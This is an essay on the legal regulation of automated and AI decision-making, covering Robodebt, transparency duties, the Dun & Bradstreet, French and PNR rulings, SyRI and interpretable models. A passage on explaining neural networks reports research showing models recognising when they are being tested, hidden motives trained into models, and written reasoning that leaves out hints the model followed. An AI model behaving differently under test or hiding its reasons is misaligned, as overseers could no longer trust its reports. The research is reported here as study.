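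New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, published in July 2020, is weaker still. More than 20 government agencies signed it voluntarily. Each agency rates its algorithms by the likelihood and severity of harm to people, and must apply the charter's commitments only to those with the highest rating. For human oversight, agencies promise to name a contact for questions, offer a way to challenge decisions, and clearly explain what part people play in them. They don't promise that a person will make any decision, so an agency could meet the last of these commitments by explaining that people play no part. The promise of a way to challenge decisions is probably the most useful to someone refused a benefit, but the charter creates no body to enforce it.

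### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that officials can hand their judgement over to very simple software. From 2016 the welfare agency Centrelink compared the income people reported while on benefits with their yearly income in tax records. If the figures did not match and the person did not supply other evidence, the system divided the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

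This method fails for anyone whose earnings vary. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. The system spreads her A$13,000 over the whole year, so it counts A$500 of income for each fortnight she was on benefits. She then receives a demand to repay money she was entitled to.

Staff had previously looked into such mismatches and could ask employers for payslips, which limited them to about 20,000 cases a year. The automated scheme started about 20,000 a week and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. According to the Federal Court judgment that approved a class action settlement in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In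 September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

The Robodebt software contained no AI and did what its designers intended. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law probably did not allow debts based on averaged income. From 2017, a member of the welfare appeals tribunal found in several cases that averages did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal against these findings, but it continued the scheme until it conceded a test case in November 2019. In 2023, a royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after being pursued for debts.

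Requiring a person to approve each debt would have slowed the scheme down but might not have stopped it, because a clerk instructed to accept averages would have signed the same demands. The agency had stopped enquiring into what a person earned in each fortnight. A useful rule would have required officials to obtain evidence of those earnings before they claimed any money.

Australia's social security law already treated a computer's decisions as those of the department's head, so a person was formally accountable, but this did not make anyone act on the warnings. The failure lay in people's decisions to run the scheme and then to continue it. Limits on delegation therefore also need to apply to senior officials, for example through a duty either to suspend an automated process that a tribunal finds unlawful or to appeal promptly.

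### The cost of requiring a person

Requiring a human to decide also harms people, most obviously through delay. If a program can confirm in a minute that a family qualifies for emergency rent support, but a rule makes the application wait three weeks for a caseworker, the family may lose its home. Caseworkers also can't work on difficult cases while they are approving routine ones.

People are inconsistent too. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), a study of American asylum decisions, found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another in the same court to 88 per cent. Differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain a gap that large. An identifiable judge signed each ruling, but this accountability did not produce equal treatment.

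Prejudice is harder to find in a person than in a program, because an auditor can run a program on a thousand pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's name. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) that an algorithm could have detained up to 42 per cent fewer defendants in New York City before trial without an increase in crime, and could have reduced racial disparities at the same time. The figure comes from a simulation that relied on estimates of what detained defendants would have done if released. Even if the true effect were half as large, a rule against using the algorithm would keep many people in jail with no benefit to public safety.

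This is a strong objection to requiring a person in every case. It is weaker against a rule that applies only to decisions involving discretion or serious harm, and it does not justify removing the right to human review. The Miami figures also suggest that human judges need to be checked more closely. Software could help by flagging rulings that differ sharply from those in similar cases.

One way to reduce the work of human review is to automate favourable decisions and leave refusals to people. Canada's immigration department does something like this with some visitor visas. Software can find that a routine applicant meets the eligibility criteria, but it cannot refuse anyone, and an officer still checks for security and other grounds for exclusion. Most applicants get a faster answer, and officers have more time for doubtful applications.

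The method does not work when a decision in one person's favour is also a decision against someone else, as in a dispute between a landlord and a tenant. Limited public funds can create the same conflict, as Conticelli's restaurant case suggests. If a fund can support 500 restaurants and software approves the first 500 that qualify, the money may be gone by the time an official reads the application of an owner who needed help with the form.

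## What transparency means

The restaurant owner whose aid application ended on an unexplained web page may not have known that software was assessing her. She did not know what the program checked or how often it made mistakes, and she could not find out why it had turned her down. A law could require the authority to tell her any one of these things without the others, and each of those duties is called transparency.

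### Four duties with one name

| Duty | Who receives what | When | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | People who deal with an AI system, or whom it helps to assess, learn that AI is in use | Before or during the contact | Very little for each notice, but people stop reading them |
| Documentation | Organisations that use the system, and regulators, receive its purpose, test results and known weaknesses | Before use, with updates | Engineers' time, and regulators' staff who can understand the material |
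| Publication | Everyone, including journalists, researchers and competitors, can read a general account of the system | At launch and at intervals | Rivals may copy the system, and applicants may game it |
| Explanation | One person receives the reasons for one decision about her | After the decision, usually on request | Work on each case, and possible exposure of trade secrets or other people's data |

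Notice is the least demanding duty, and explanation usually depends on it, because people do not ask about a system they have never heard of. *Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) reports that several public bodies kept their use of opaque algorithms secret. A French law of 2016 requires both notice and explanation. Administrative bodies must state on an individual decision that they used an algorithm to reach it, and the person affected can then ask for the program's rules and main characteristics. But notices are easy to ignore. One April Fool's Day, the British retailer GameStation added a clause to its terms claiming customers' immortal souls, and more than 7,000 people clicked "I accept".

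Documentation gives more detail to people who can use it, but someone has to check that it is true. Volkswagen wrote code to make its cars appear cleaner in regulators' emissions tests than they were on the road. A regulator who read only the company's documents would not have learned of the fraud.

Information about a whole system can reveal patterns that an explanation of a single decision, however honest, could not. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will commit further crimes. It found that among people who did not reoffend, African Americans were almost twice as likely as whites to have been labelled "high risk". Critics could dispute the analysis only because both sides had figures for many defendants.

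### Three types of opacity

How far an organisation can meet the more demanding duties depends on why its system is hard to understand. Chesterman distinguishes three reasons, and each allows a different remedy.

Proprietary opacity exists because the owner keeps a system secret to protect an investment. A court willing to order disclosure can end it. A Wisconsin judge cited a COMPAS score when he sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, but neither Loomis nor the judge knew how the program had calculated it. This was because the company withheld the weights as a trade secret, not because the mathematics was too complex. According to the company's manual, the score for violent reoffending comes from an equation that weighs a history of violence and noncompliance against age, age at first arrest and education. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016, partly because Loomis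 had been able to check the answers he gave and partly because the score was "not determinative". In another case in 2017, a Californian appeal court was stricter and excluded evidence from a program, partly because the developer would not share the formula with other scientists.

A system has complex opacity when understanding it takes specialist skill, often because different teams have added to it over the years. An expert can examine the system and report to a court. Courts already use experts this way in disputes over medicine or engineering, but somebody has to pay them.

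Natural opacity arises when a system has learned its behaviour from data and nobody, including its makers, can explain how it works in terms people understand. In 2016, Google's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go with strategies that its programmers could not explain. For such a system, a court order may produce only a file of billions of numbers that an expert may be unable to interpret. Chesterman sees three ways to respond: find new forms of explanation, accept that some machine decisions have none, or keep machines out of certain decisions. He thinks acceptance is reasonable in medicine, for example, where doctors prescribe drugs that have succeeded in trials even if nobody knows exactly how they work.

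This opacity is not entirely natural, since a lender that uses a neural network could often have used a simple scorecard instead. The types of opacity also overlap. A lender's network may be secret and badly patched as well as naturally opaque, and a court order to disclose it would then remove only the secrecy.

Anyone who can run a naturally opaque system can still experiment on it. An auditor, for example, can look for bias by changing only the name on a file. The same method can give an applicant a counterfactual explanation, a description of what change in the input would have altered the result. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) gives the example of a lender telling an applicant that she would have received the loan if she had asked for $16,000 less. The lender can find this out without understanding how the model works internally.

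### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people who are subject to solely automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars argued for years about whether this includes an explanation of the individual decision. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts, the regulation mentions an explanation only in recital 71, and a recital does not bind. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided the question in favour of applicants on 27 February 2025. (The AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, with its own conditions.)

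The applicant, CK, wanted a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had found her not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the logic behind the assessment, and D&B went to court, arguing that the logic was a trade secret. D&B had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. In October 2019 a federal court held that this information was insufficient. The judgment became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, declined. The city considered that D&B had met its duty, although D&B had told CK nothing more since the judgment.

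CK then went to a second court, which appointed an expert to say what D&B had to disclose. The expert's list included the data D&B had used, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also said D&B should list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answers. She had good reason to check them, because the score D&B had shown her indicated very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

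The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which did not adopt this list. It held that CK had a right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used and how. The judges reasoned that the right exists so that people can contest automated decisions, as the GDPR allows, which they can hardly do without understanding the reasons.

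For this purpose, the explanation must be concise and intelligible. A formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed account of every step, because most applicants could not follow either. The company must give an explanation even if the calculation is complex, so a lender cannot refuse on the ground that its neural network is beyond explanation. The court suggested that a national judge might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. If D&B had in fact used a different assessment from the one it showed CK, it also had to explain the difference.

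Austrian law generally denied people access if it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a state may not decide the outcome in advance. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure protects other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list. The judgment gives little guidance on how to weigh the competing interests, except that the applicant should not be refused all information.

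*Explaining credit scores* (Langenbucher and Bauer, 2025) distinguishes global explanations, which describe how the whole model works and may reveal a trade secret, from local explanations, which cover only one result. Local explanations could help protect trade secrets because a competitor usually cannot reconstruct the model from the explanation of a single result.

Langenbucher and Bauer, however, doubt that the ruling helps consumers. They read it as denying applicants the formula, which independent experts could have simplified and tested. This reading may go too far, since the judges said that a formula alone does not explain a decision, and left authorities to decide on disclosure where a company claims secrecy. Their other criticism is harder to answer. Several changes could often have reversed a refusal, and the company can mention whichever one makes the model look most reasonable.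 Nobody without access to the model can easily tell when this happens. Langenbucher and Bauer therefore want a neutral body to examine the model and produce standardised explanations.

### A letter to a refused applicant

Suppose a phone company scores its own applicants and turns one of them down. A letter like this would probably satisfy the court:

> We refused your application because your score was 540 and we require 600. We calculated the score from your payment record over the past three years, how long you have lived at your address, and the number of credit accounts you hold. Two unpaid bills, from March and June, lowered your score the most. Your recent move also lowered it. If our records had shown the June bill as paid, your score would have been 610 and we would have accepted you. You can correct these records, send us your comments, or ask a member of staff to review the decision.

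If the applicant did pay the June bill, the letter tells her exactly what to send. The letter is much less useful if the records are correct and the model is flawed. It leaves out the weights, so she cannot recalculate the 540 or confirm the 610. It also leaves out other changes that would have helped. Perhaps she would have reached 600 if she had not moved house, but refusing her for moving sounds less reasonable than refusing her for an unpaid bill, and the company had no reason to mention it.

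The letter does not show how many people with a score of 540 pay their bills, why the company chose 600, or whether women and men with similar finances receive similar scores. An auditor would need the company's documentation and a large number of cases to answer those questions.

### Explaining large neural networks

The phone company's model has a few inputs, and an engineer could try changing each one. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, may take in many pages of free text, and any word could affect the answer. Researchers who want to know why such a model did something can vary its input, examine its internal states, or ask it to explain.

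Varying the input has produced the clearest answers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated investigator that looks for odd behaviour in a model and then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma model gave the output range of a short computer function as 2 to 9, instead of 2 to 11, in 26 of 30 attempts. After the investigator renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts, so the names had evidently caused it.

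Each investigation costs about $1 to $2, which a bank could afford for a disputed loan. But the method finds only causes the investigator thinks to test. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or to miss something important, and they treat only the measured effect of each edit as established.

Tools that examine a model's internal states also have other uses. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method in which one copy of a model turns the numbers inside the original into text, and another copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from that text. Both copies are trained to make the reconstruction close. The descriptions indicated that Claude recognised a test on 26 per cent of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations. Auditors looking for a motive that researchers had deliberately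 trained into a model found it 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the method and less than 3 per cent without it. Anthropic warns that the descriptions sometimes contain invented details, and that the method takes too much computation to apply to every word of a long transcript.

These tools have so far been poor at answering the question a refused applicant would ask, which is what caused the refusal. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. The predictor did no better with any of three tools, including Anthropic's, than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them as cause and effect.

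Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, later reduced the number of false claims in the descriptions, but their version was no better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest this may be because a model's internal states contain little information about what it would have done in other circumstances. If so, better tools of this kind will not replace experiments.

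Two leading research groups have also moved away from trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had changed its focus from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team used to work mainly towards fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks and now concentrates on safety work with nearer-term results. Nobody could currently comply, therefore, with a law that required a complete account of how a large model reached an output.

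Asking the model to explain its answer is the easiest method and the least reliable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. Studies from 2023 and 2025 found that this reasoning can be incomplete even though it reads like an explanation, because models followed a hint planted in the question without mentioning it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) attributes this to training, which rewards the right answer even if the model didn't reach it through the reasoning it wrote down.

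Some of the evidence on written reasoning is positive. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than others, though that study tested only one type of hint. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes research in which models relied more on their written steps when a problem needed more computation. This helps a refused borrower little, because a model may be able to judge a simple application without writing anything down. Newer models also need the written steps less. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without them.

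Training might improve models' accounts of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models became substantially better at this, even on types of prompt absent from the training. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words had weaker and more mixed results.

For now, a bank should treat a language model's stated reason for refusing a loan as a guess. The Court of Justice requires a description of the procedure "actually applied", and the model's text may sound convincing without providing one. The bank can test the stated reason by changing the fact the model cited and rerunning the application many times, since the same model may give different answers to the same input. If the model still refuses just as often, the stated reason probably did not decide the case.

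### Transparency without accountability

A true explanation has no effect unless someone has a duty to respond to it and someone has the power to correct the decision. CK won a final judgment in 2019, but more than five years later the courts were still working out what D&B had to tell her, and she had not yet been able to use the explanation to challenge her score.

Few people would persist for so long over a phone contract. Chesterman expects only the most motivated to ask for explanations. He fears the right could end up like consent in data protection law, where clicking "I accept" makes a practice look legitimate although nobody has really agreed to it.

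Professionals can also receive information they cannot use. When the Wisconsin court upheld Loomis's sentence, it required future reports containing a COMPAS score to carry a written warning that the company keeps the weights secret, that nobody has yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest the program may overestimate the danger posed by minority offenders. This warning gives a judge reason to distrust a score of eight out of ten, but no way to tell whether it should have been a six.

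She may not want to depart from it anyway. In a Canadian survey that Chesterman cites, many lawyers and judges favoured such tools even though they didn't think them especially good at prediction. This was partly because using them reduced the risk of blame if a decision turned out badly. A longer warning would not remove that motive, but requiring her to give independent reasons for the sentence might.

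Regulators are better placed than either CK or the judge. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can demand all the information it needs for its work, and its staff must keep confidential information secret, so trade secrecy is a weak reason for withholding a model from them. An authority could rerun the phone company's model with a different address to see how much the applicant's move had lowered her score. It could then order the company to change how it scores everyone. For all this, it would need staff who can test a model and time to take up a dispute over €10 a month.

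## When opaque or self-changing systems may not be used

If transparency is only a duty to disclose, a public body can disclose what it knows about a program it cannot explain and keep using it. Some courts have gone further and ruled that a public body that must explain its decisions may not use a process that leaves it unable to do so. Transparency then governs which systems the body may choose as well as what it must tell people afterwards.

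### The French decision of 2018

In 2018, the French parliament adapted national data protection law to the GDPR. It also widened the exceptions to the rule against solely automated decisions, so that public bodies could decide individual cases by algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged the bill before the Constitutional Council, which can review French laws before they take effect. They argued that officials would stop judging individual situations themselves. The senators were especially worried about self-learning algorithms, which may revise the rules they apply. An authority using one might not know which rules had produced a decision, and could not publish them in advance.

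The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018) upheld the provision on 12 June 2018, but on strict conditions. The reasoning has five steps:

1. The bill only lets an authority use an algorithm to apply rules and criteria that the authority has defined in advance. The government therefore does not hand its power to make regulations to a program.
2. The authority must meet the duties of notice and explanation that French law has imposed since 2016. If it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without harming a secret or interest that the law protects, it may not base an individual decision solely on that algorithm.
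3. The person must be able to appeal within the administration, and the authority may not rely solely on the algorithm when it decides the appeal. If the case goes to court, the judge can demand the algorithm's characteristics.
4. The algorithm may not use sensitive data.
5. The authority must understand the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled her case. It therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

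A protected secret is normally a reason to tell the applicant less. In the second step, the French rule lets an authority keep the secret or automate the decision, but not both. A tax office, for example, may hide its fraud criteria as long as a person makes the decision.

The fifth step may cover more than self-changing programs. The explicit ban concerns only algorithms that revise themselves, but it rests on the duty to explain a decision in detail, which applies equally to a fixed neural network that nobody can interpret. An amendment proposed in the Assemblée nationale used nearly the same words about explanation. According to its explanatory note, the wording would stop authorities from automating decisions with algorithms they cannot explain, such as those based on deep learning, the technique behind large neural networks.

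These rules apply only when the algorithm is the sole basis for the decision. An authority can avoid the ban by involving an official in the decision, and the Conseil constitutionnel did not say how much that official has to do. The word "solely" in the GDPR causes the same difficulty.

### The European ruling on passenger data

A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send national passenger information units the booking data of everyone who flies into or out of the Union. The units use the data to look for people involved in terrorism or serious crime. Their computers compare it with lists of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria", which are profiles meant to pick out suspects the police do not yet know. For example, a profile might cover passengers who paid cash for a last-minute ticket on a route popular with drug traffickers.

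A Belgian human rights group challenged the national law implementing the directive, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. The judges held that the word "pre-determined" excludes self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". They added that it might be impossible to understand why such a system had flagged a passenger. The officer who must check each match by hand could then not do so properly, and the passenger might lose her right to an effective remedy in court.

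The officer's check is essential because most matches are likely to be wrong. Suppose ten of a million passengers are involved in serious crime. If a program flags nine of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, it produces about 1,000 false matches, and more than 99 per cent of the people it flags are innocent. An officer who knows that the program flagged a passenger for buying a last-minute ticket can look for an innocent reason, such as a funeral. If she doesn't know why the program flagged someone, she has to investigate each passenger from scratch or trust the program.

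A human reviewer may check a program's result poorly even when she is given the reasons for it. In *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula doubt that officials can deal meaningfully with thousands of false matches. They also cite studies suggesting that reviewers are quicker to accept a program's result when it fits their own prejudices.

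The European court was more tolerant of secrecy than its French counterpart. During the administrative procedure, the authorities need not tell a passenger what the criteria are, provided she understands enough about how they work to decide whether to sue. If she sues, the judges must be able to examine the criteria and the programs. She must be able to examine them too, unless this would threaten state security.

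Lawyers disagree about whether the ruling excludes all machine learning. Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, thinks it does not. On his reading, it prohibits systems that change their criteria without human involvement, or that are too opaque for people to challenge the results. The prohibition may cover most of the AI software available when he wrote, but future software might give satisfactory reasons for its results, and some training methods already combine automatic learning with human intervention. He warns that security agencies could avoid the prohibition by choosing systems of these kinds.

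Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, calls the ruling a de facto ban on machine learning wherever it prevents an effective remedy. She doubts that agencies will easily find a system that escapes the ban. Choosing a model's inputs in advance does not make the rules it learns pre-determined. A method that makes a model more interpretable to specialists may also not give a court the explanation it needs. Janneke Gerards takes a middle position in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023). She finds the passage ambiguous but thinks it allows machine learning only under very strict conditions.

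The wording favours Thönnes, because the phrase about human intervention or review would be pointless if the court had meant to exclude every learning system. But the court's concern about opacity applies whether or not a system is still changing, so in practice it may exclude nearly as many systems as Kuşkonmaz expects.

### A model retrained every month

Suppose a passenger information unit uses a model trained on past cases. At the start of each month, the unit retrains the model on the latest results. An official looks at the test figures and approves the new version, which then stays fixed until the next month.

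On the narrow reading of the European ruling, the unit may do this because a person reviews every change before it affects a passenger. The directive also requires units to review their criteria regularly, and the court wants them to use their experience to reduce false matches, which retraining could help them do.

On the wide reading, the official's approval is not enough, because the directive requires the unit to set the criteria. Here the training procedure sets them, and the official only accepts the outcome. If nobody in the unit can tell why the model flagged a passenger, it makes no difference to her whether the model changed yesterday or a year ago.

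The French rule does not cover police profiling of this kind, but a welfare office could retrain a model for benefit decisions in the same way. The official's signature would count as validation, but the rule also requires control, and her control depends on what she can see of the model. If the model is a table giving points for twelve factors, she can see that retraining has doubled the points for a recent change of address. She can ask why and refuse to approve it. If the model is a neural network and she sees only that its accuracy has risen from 91 to 92 per cent, she approves rules she does not know. She also could not explain in detail to an applicant why a benefit was refused.

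Both rulings make most sense if they separately require that a person review the changes and that someone be able to explain the results. The points table can meet both requirements, while the neural network meets the first but probably fails the second.

Retraining also creates a problem of evidence. A passenger whom the model flags in March may not get to court until November, by which time eight newer versions have replaced the one that flagged her. The judges can examine how the model worked in her case only if the unit has kept the March version.

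A safer method is to use machine learning only to suggest patterns. If the model finds that a combination of route, payment and booking time often precedes an arrest, officers can investigate why, check whether the pattern is a proxy for ethnic origin, and write a fixed rule. The screening program then applies only rules that people have written. Screening will be somewhat less accurate if the useful patterns are too complicated to write down, and officers may approve a suggested pattern as carelessly as they would approve a match.

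### Secret systems in court

Even a simple program can be impossible to challenge if the authority using it keeps it secret. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to link official records and identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data. A group of organisations sued, claiming that SyRI used deep learning to look for patterns in the records of large numbers of people. The government replied that SyRI only compared existing records using a simple decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. But the government would not disclose the risk model or the indicators, because people might then adjust their behaviour.

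The Hague District Court (2020) found that it could not assess whether the government's description of SyRI was correct, because the government had not given it verifiable information. The court assumed that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, but noted that the legislation allowed it. The government did not have to notify people when SyRI reported them as a risk, even though the report could stay on a register for two years. Human Rights Watch (2020) pointed out that people under suspicion could hardly challenge an investigation without knowing how the model worked.

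The Hague District Court announced in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* that the SyRI legislation violated the right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the Convention. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants. Several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019.

The French rule would probably not have stopped SyRI, because Dutch law did not allow a risk report to be the sole basis for enforcement. The Hague court left open whether the reports were automated decisions under the GDPR. It relied on the right to private life, which let it consider the effect of a secret risk label before anyone had made a formal decision.

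The government reasonably worried that publishing its indicators could show fraudsters what to hide. But this did not justify withholding all verifiable information from the court, which could have examined the model in confidence if the law allowed it. Without such an examination, a government can avoid any rule on self-learning systems by denying that it uses such a system. Kuşkonmaz reports a similar problem with an EU system for screening travellers who do not need visas. When researchers asked about its risk indicators, the EU border agency Frontex denied that the system should count as AI.

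In Houston, Texas, even the school district did not know how its system worked. From 2011, the district rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the scores and treated its method as a trade secret. According to Courthouse News, the district set a goal of firing 85 per cent of the teachers it rated as ineffective. The district said it never dismissed anyone for a low score alone, but a judge found that the evidence showed otherwise.

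The constitutional question was whether the teachers could defend themselves. American public bodies must give a teacher the reasons for a dismissal in enough detail for her to show any error. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) explains why the teachers could not show errors in their scores. The district did not check the scores, and it conceded that teachers could not reproduce them from the information they had. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite much greater access to the code. A teacher could therefore lose her job because of an unnoticed mistake in the data or the software. Even if the district found a mistake, it would not promptly correct the score, because this meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district and could change other teachers' scores.

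The judge let this part of the teachers' case go to trial. He wrote that if an agency bases important employment decisions on a secret algorithm that denies people due process, the remedy is to strike down the policy and leave the trade secret alone. Under that remedy, the district could not use the scores to dismiss teachers, but SAS would not have to reveal its method.

The parties settled in October 2017, before trial. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on these scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The case is therefore a weaker precedent than a final judgment would have been, but the effect on the district was much the same.

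A year earlier, Wisconsin's Supreme Court had reached the opposite result in *State v. Loomis*, allowing courts to use the secret COMPAS score in sentencing if it came with written warnings. The Houston judge mentioned the case in a footnote and described the score as a "non-determinative factor". Loomis could also check the answers he had given, while the teachers' scores depended on the test results of all the other pupils, which the teachers could not check.

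These differences do not fully justify the different results. A prison sentence is a greater harm than the loss of a job, and Loomis could not check how the program had weighted his answers. It is also hard to say that the score was not determinative. Chesterman, in *AI’s “Black Box” Problem*, writes that the trial judge ruled out probation because the program rated Loomis as likely to reoffend, although the Supreme Court found enough support for the sentence in other factors.

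Defendants whose sentences are changed by the score need a way to test it, and if it never changes a sentence, a court loses nothing by leaving it out. Judges do consider a lot of evidence that would not be decisive alone, but the defence can cross-examine an expert witness about how she reached her opinion. A written warning about a secret formula is a poor substitute for cross-examination. The Houston approach is therefore better for sentencing too.

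Courts can also order disclosure and let the authority keep using its system. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give the transparency group Civio the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. The government had argued that disclosure would harm intellectual property and security. BOSCO applies fixed legal criteria, so experts can check from the code whether it applies them correctly. Disclosure would help much less with a large neural network, for which the right to an explanation under the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment of February 2025 is more useful.

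France had a case similar to SyRI. *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (2025) mentions that associations had gone to the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, over the risk scores that family benefit offices give claimants. The case was still pending when the study appeared. If the offices use the scores only to choose whom to investigate, the 2018 decision may not help the claimants, because decisions about their benefits would not be based solely on the scores. They would then need a privacy argument, like the one that succeeded in The Hague, or a discrimination argument.

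### The case for interpretable models

These courts mostly objected to secrecy or to uncontrolled change. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to opaque models even if they are public and fixed. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that developers should build models that people can understand, instead of building opaque ones and trying to explain them afterwards.

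Her best-known example is an alternative to COMPAS. A program searched data on defendants in Florida and produced a short list of rules. The list predicts another arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. On these data, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which can use more than a hundred pieces of information. Defendants can check in a few seconds whether the court has applied the list correctly. They can also see that it treats young men worse than young women, and can object to that.

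Rudin infers that opaque models often gain no accuracy from their complexity, at least when the data consist of meaningful items such as age or income. Many different models usually fit such data about equally well, so one of them may well be simple.

She also thinks that explanations of opaque models are inherently unreliable. If an explanation matched the model in every case, the court could use it instead of the model. If it matches in only nine cases out of ten, one defendant in ten gets a wrong account of why the model labelled him dangerous and does not know it is wrong.

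Simple models also make mistakes in the data easier to correct. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, was refused parole and then found an error in one of the answers used to calculate his COMPAS score. He could not show how much the error mattered, because the weights were secret. With a points table, he could have recalculated the score himself.

Rudin suggests banning opaque models only for certain high-stakes decisions, and only where an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. This would be useful because a company that sells a secret model has little reason to look for a simple one that its customers could copy.

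### Accuracy and human opacity

The obvious objection is that opaque models are sometimes much more accurate. This is common with images and free text, where single data points such as the brightness of one pixel mean little. Rudin's group has built networks that identify a bird by matching parts of it to parts of earlier pictures, with accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. But nobody has built an interpretable model that can read a long medical history as well as a large language model. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that proven accuracy should matter more in medicine than explanations.

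Rudin's proposal withstands the objection because it never requires anyone to choose a less accurate model. But her rule therefore has no effect in the hardest cases, where the opaque model is more accurate. A strict rule such as the French one applies in those cases too, so its supporters have to show that an explanation is worth some additional errors.

An interpretable model is sometimes better than a more accurate opaque one, because people can use its explanations to correct errors. Suppose an interpretable model decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 500 wrong, while an opaque one gets 450 wrong. If the explanations help a fifth of the 500 people win an appeal, 400 errors remain. The opaque model is then worse unless at least 50 of its 450 errors are also corrected. But if it had made only 200 errors, it would be better even without any successful appeals.

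Appeals matter less in medicine because a patient usually cannot correct a program's reading of her scan, even with a good explanation of it. Accuracy should therefore count for more. Chesterman, who also accepts unexplained results in medicine, notes that people generally expect a court to assess the individual case, not to predict the most likely outcome from many other cases.

Another objection is that human reasoning is opaque too. A caseworker may believe she refused an applicant because of missing documents when she was really influenced by his accent. John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard compared with people. Gerards likewise doubts that human profiling of air passengers would be more transparent or produce fewer false matches, and notes that officers are also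 prone to stereotypes.

One reply is that the reasons an official gives do not have to describe her thinking perfectly. A judge may have been irritated by a defendant, but she still has to write a judgment that justifies the sentence, and a higher court can overturn it if the reasons are bad. This helps the critics of opaque models less than it first appears to, because if written reasons are enough, an official could take advice from an opaque model and then justify the decision independently. The French rule allows this, and it is acceptable if the official would have decided differently had she lacked good reasons of her own.

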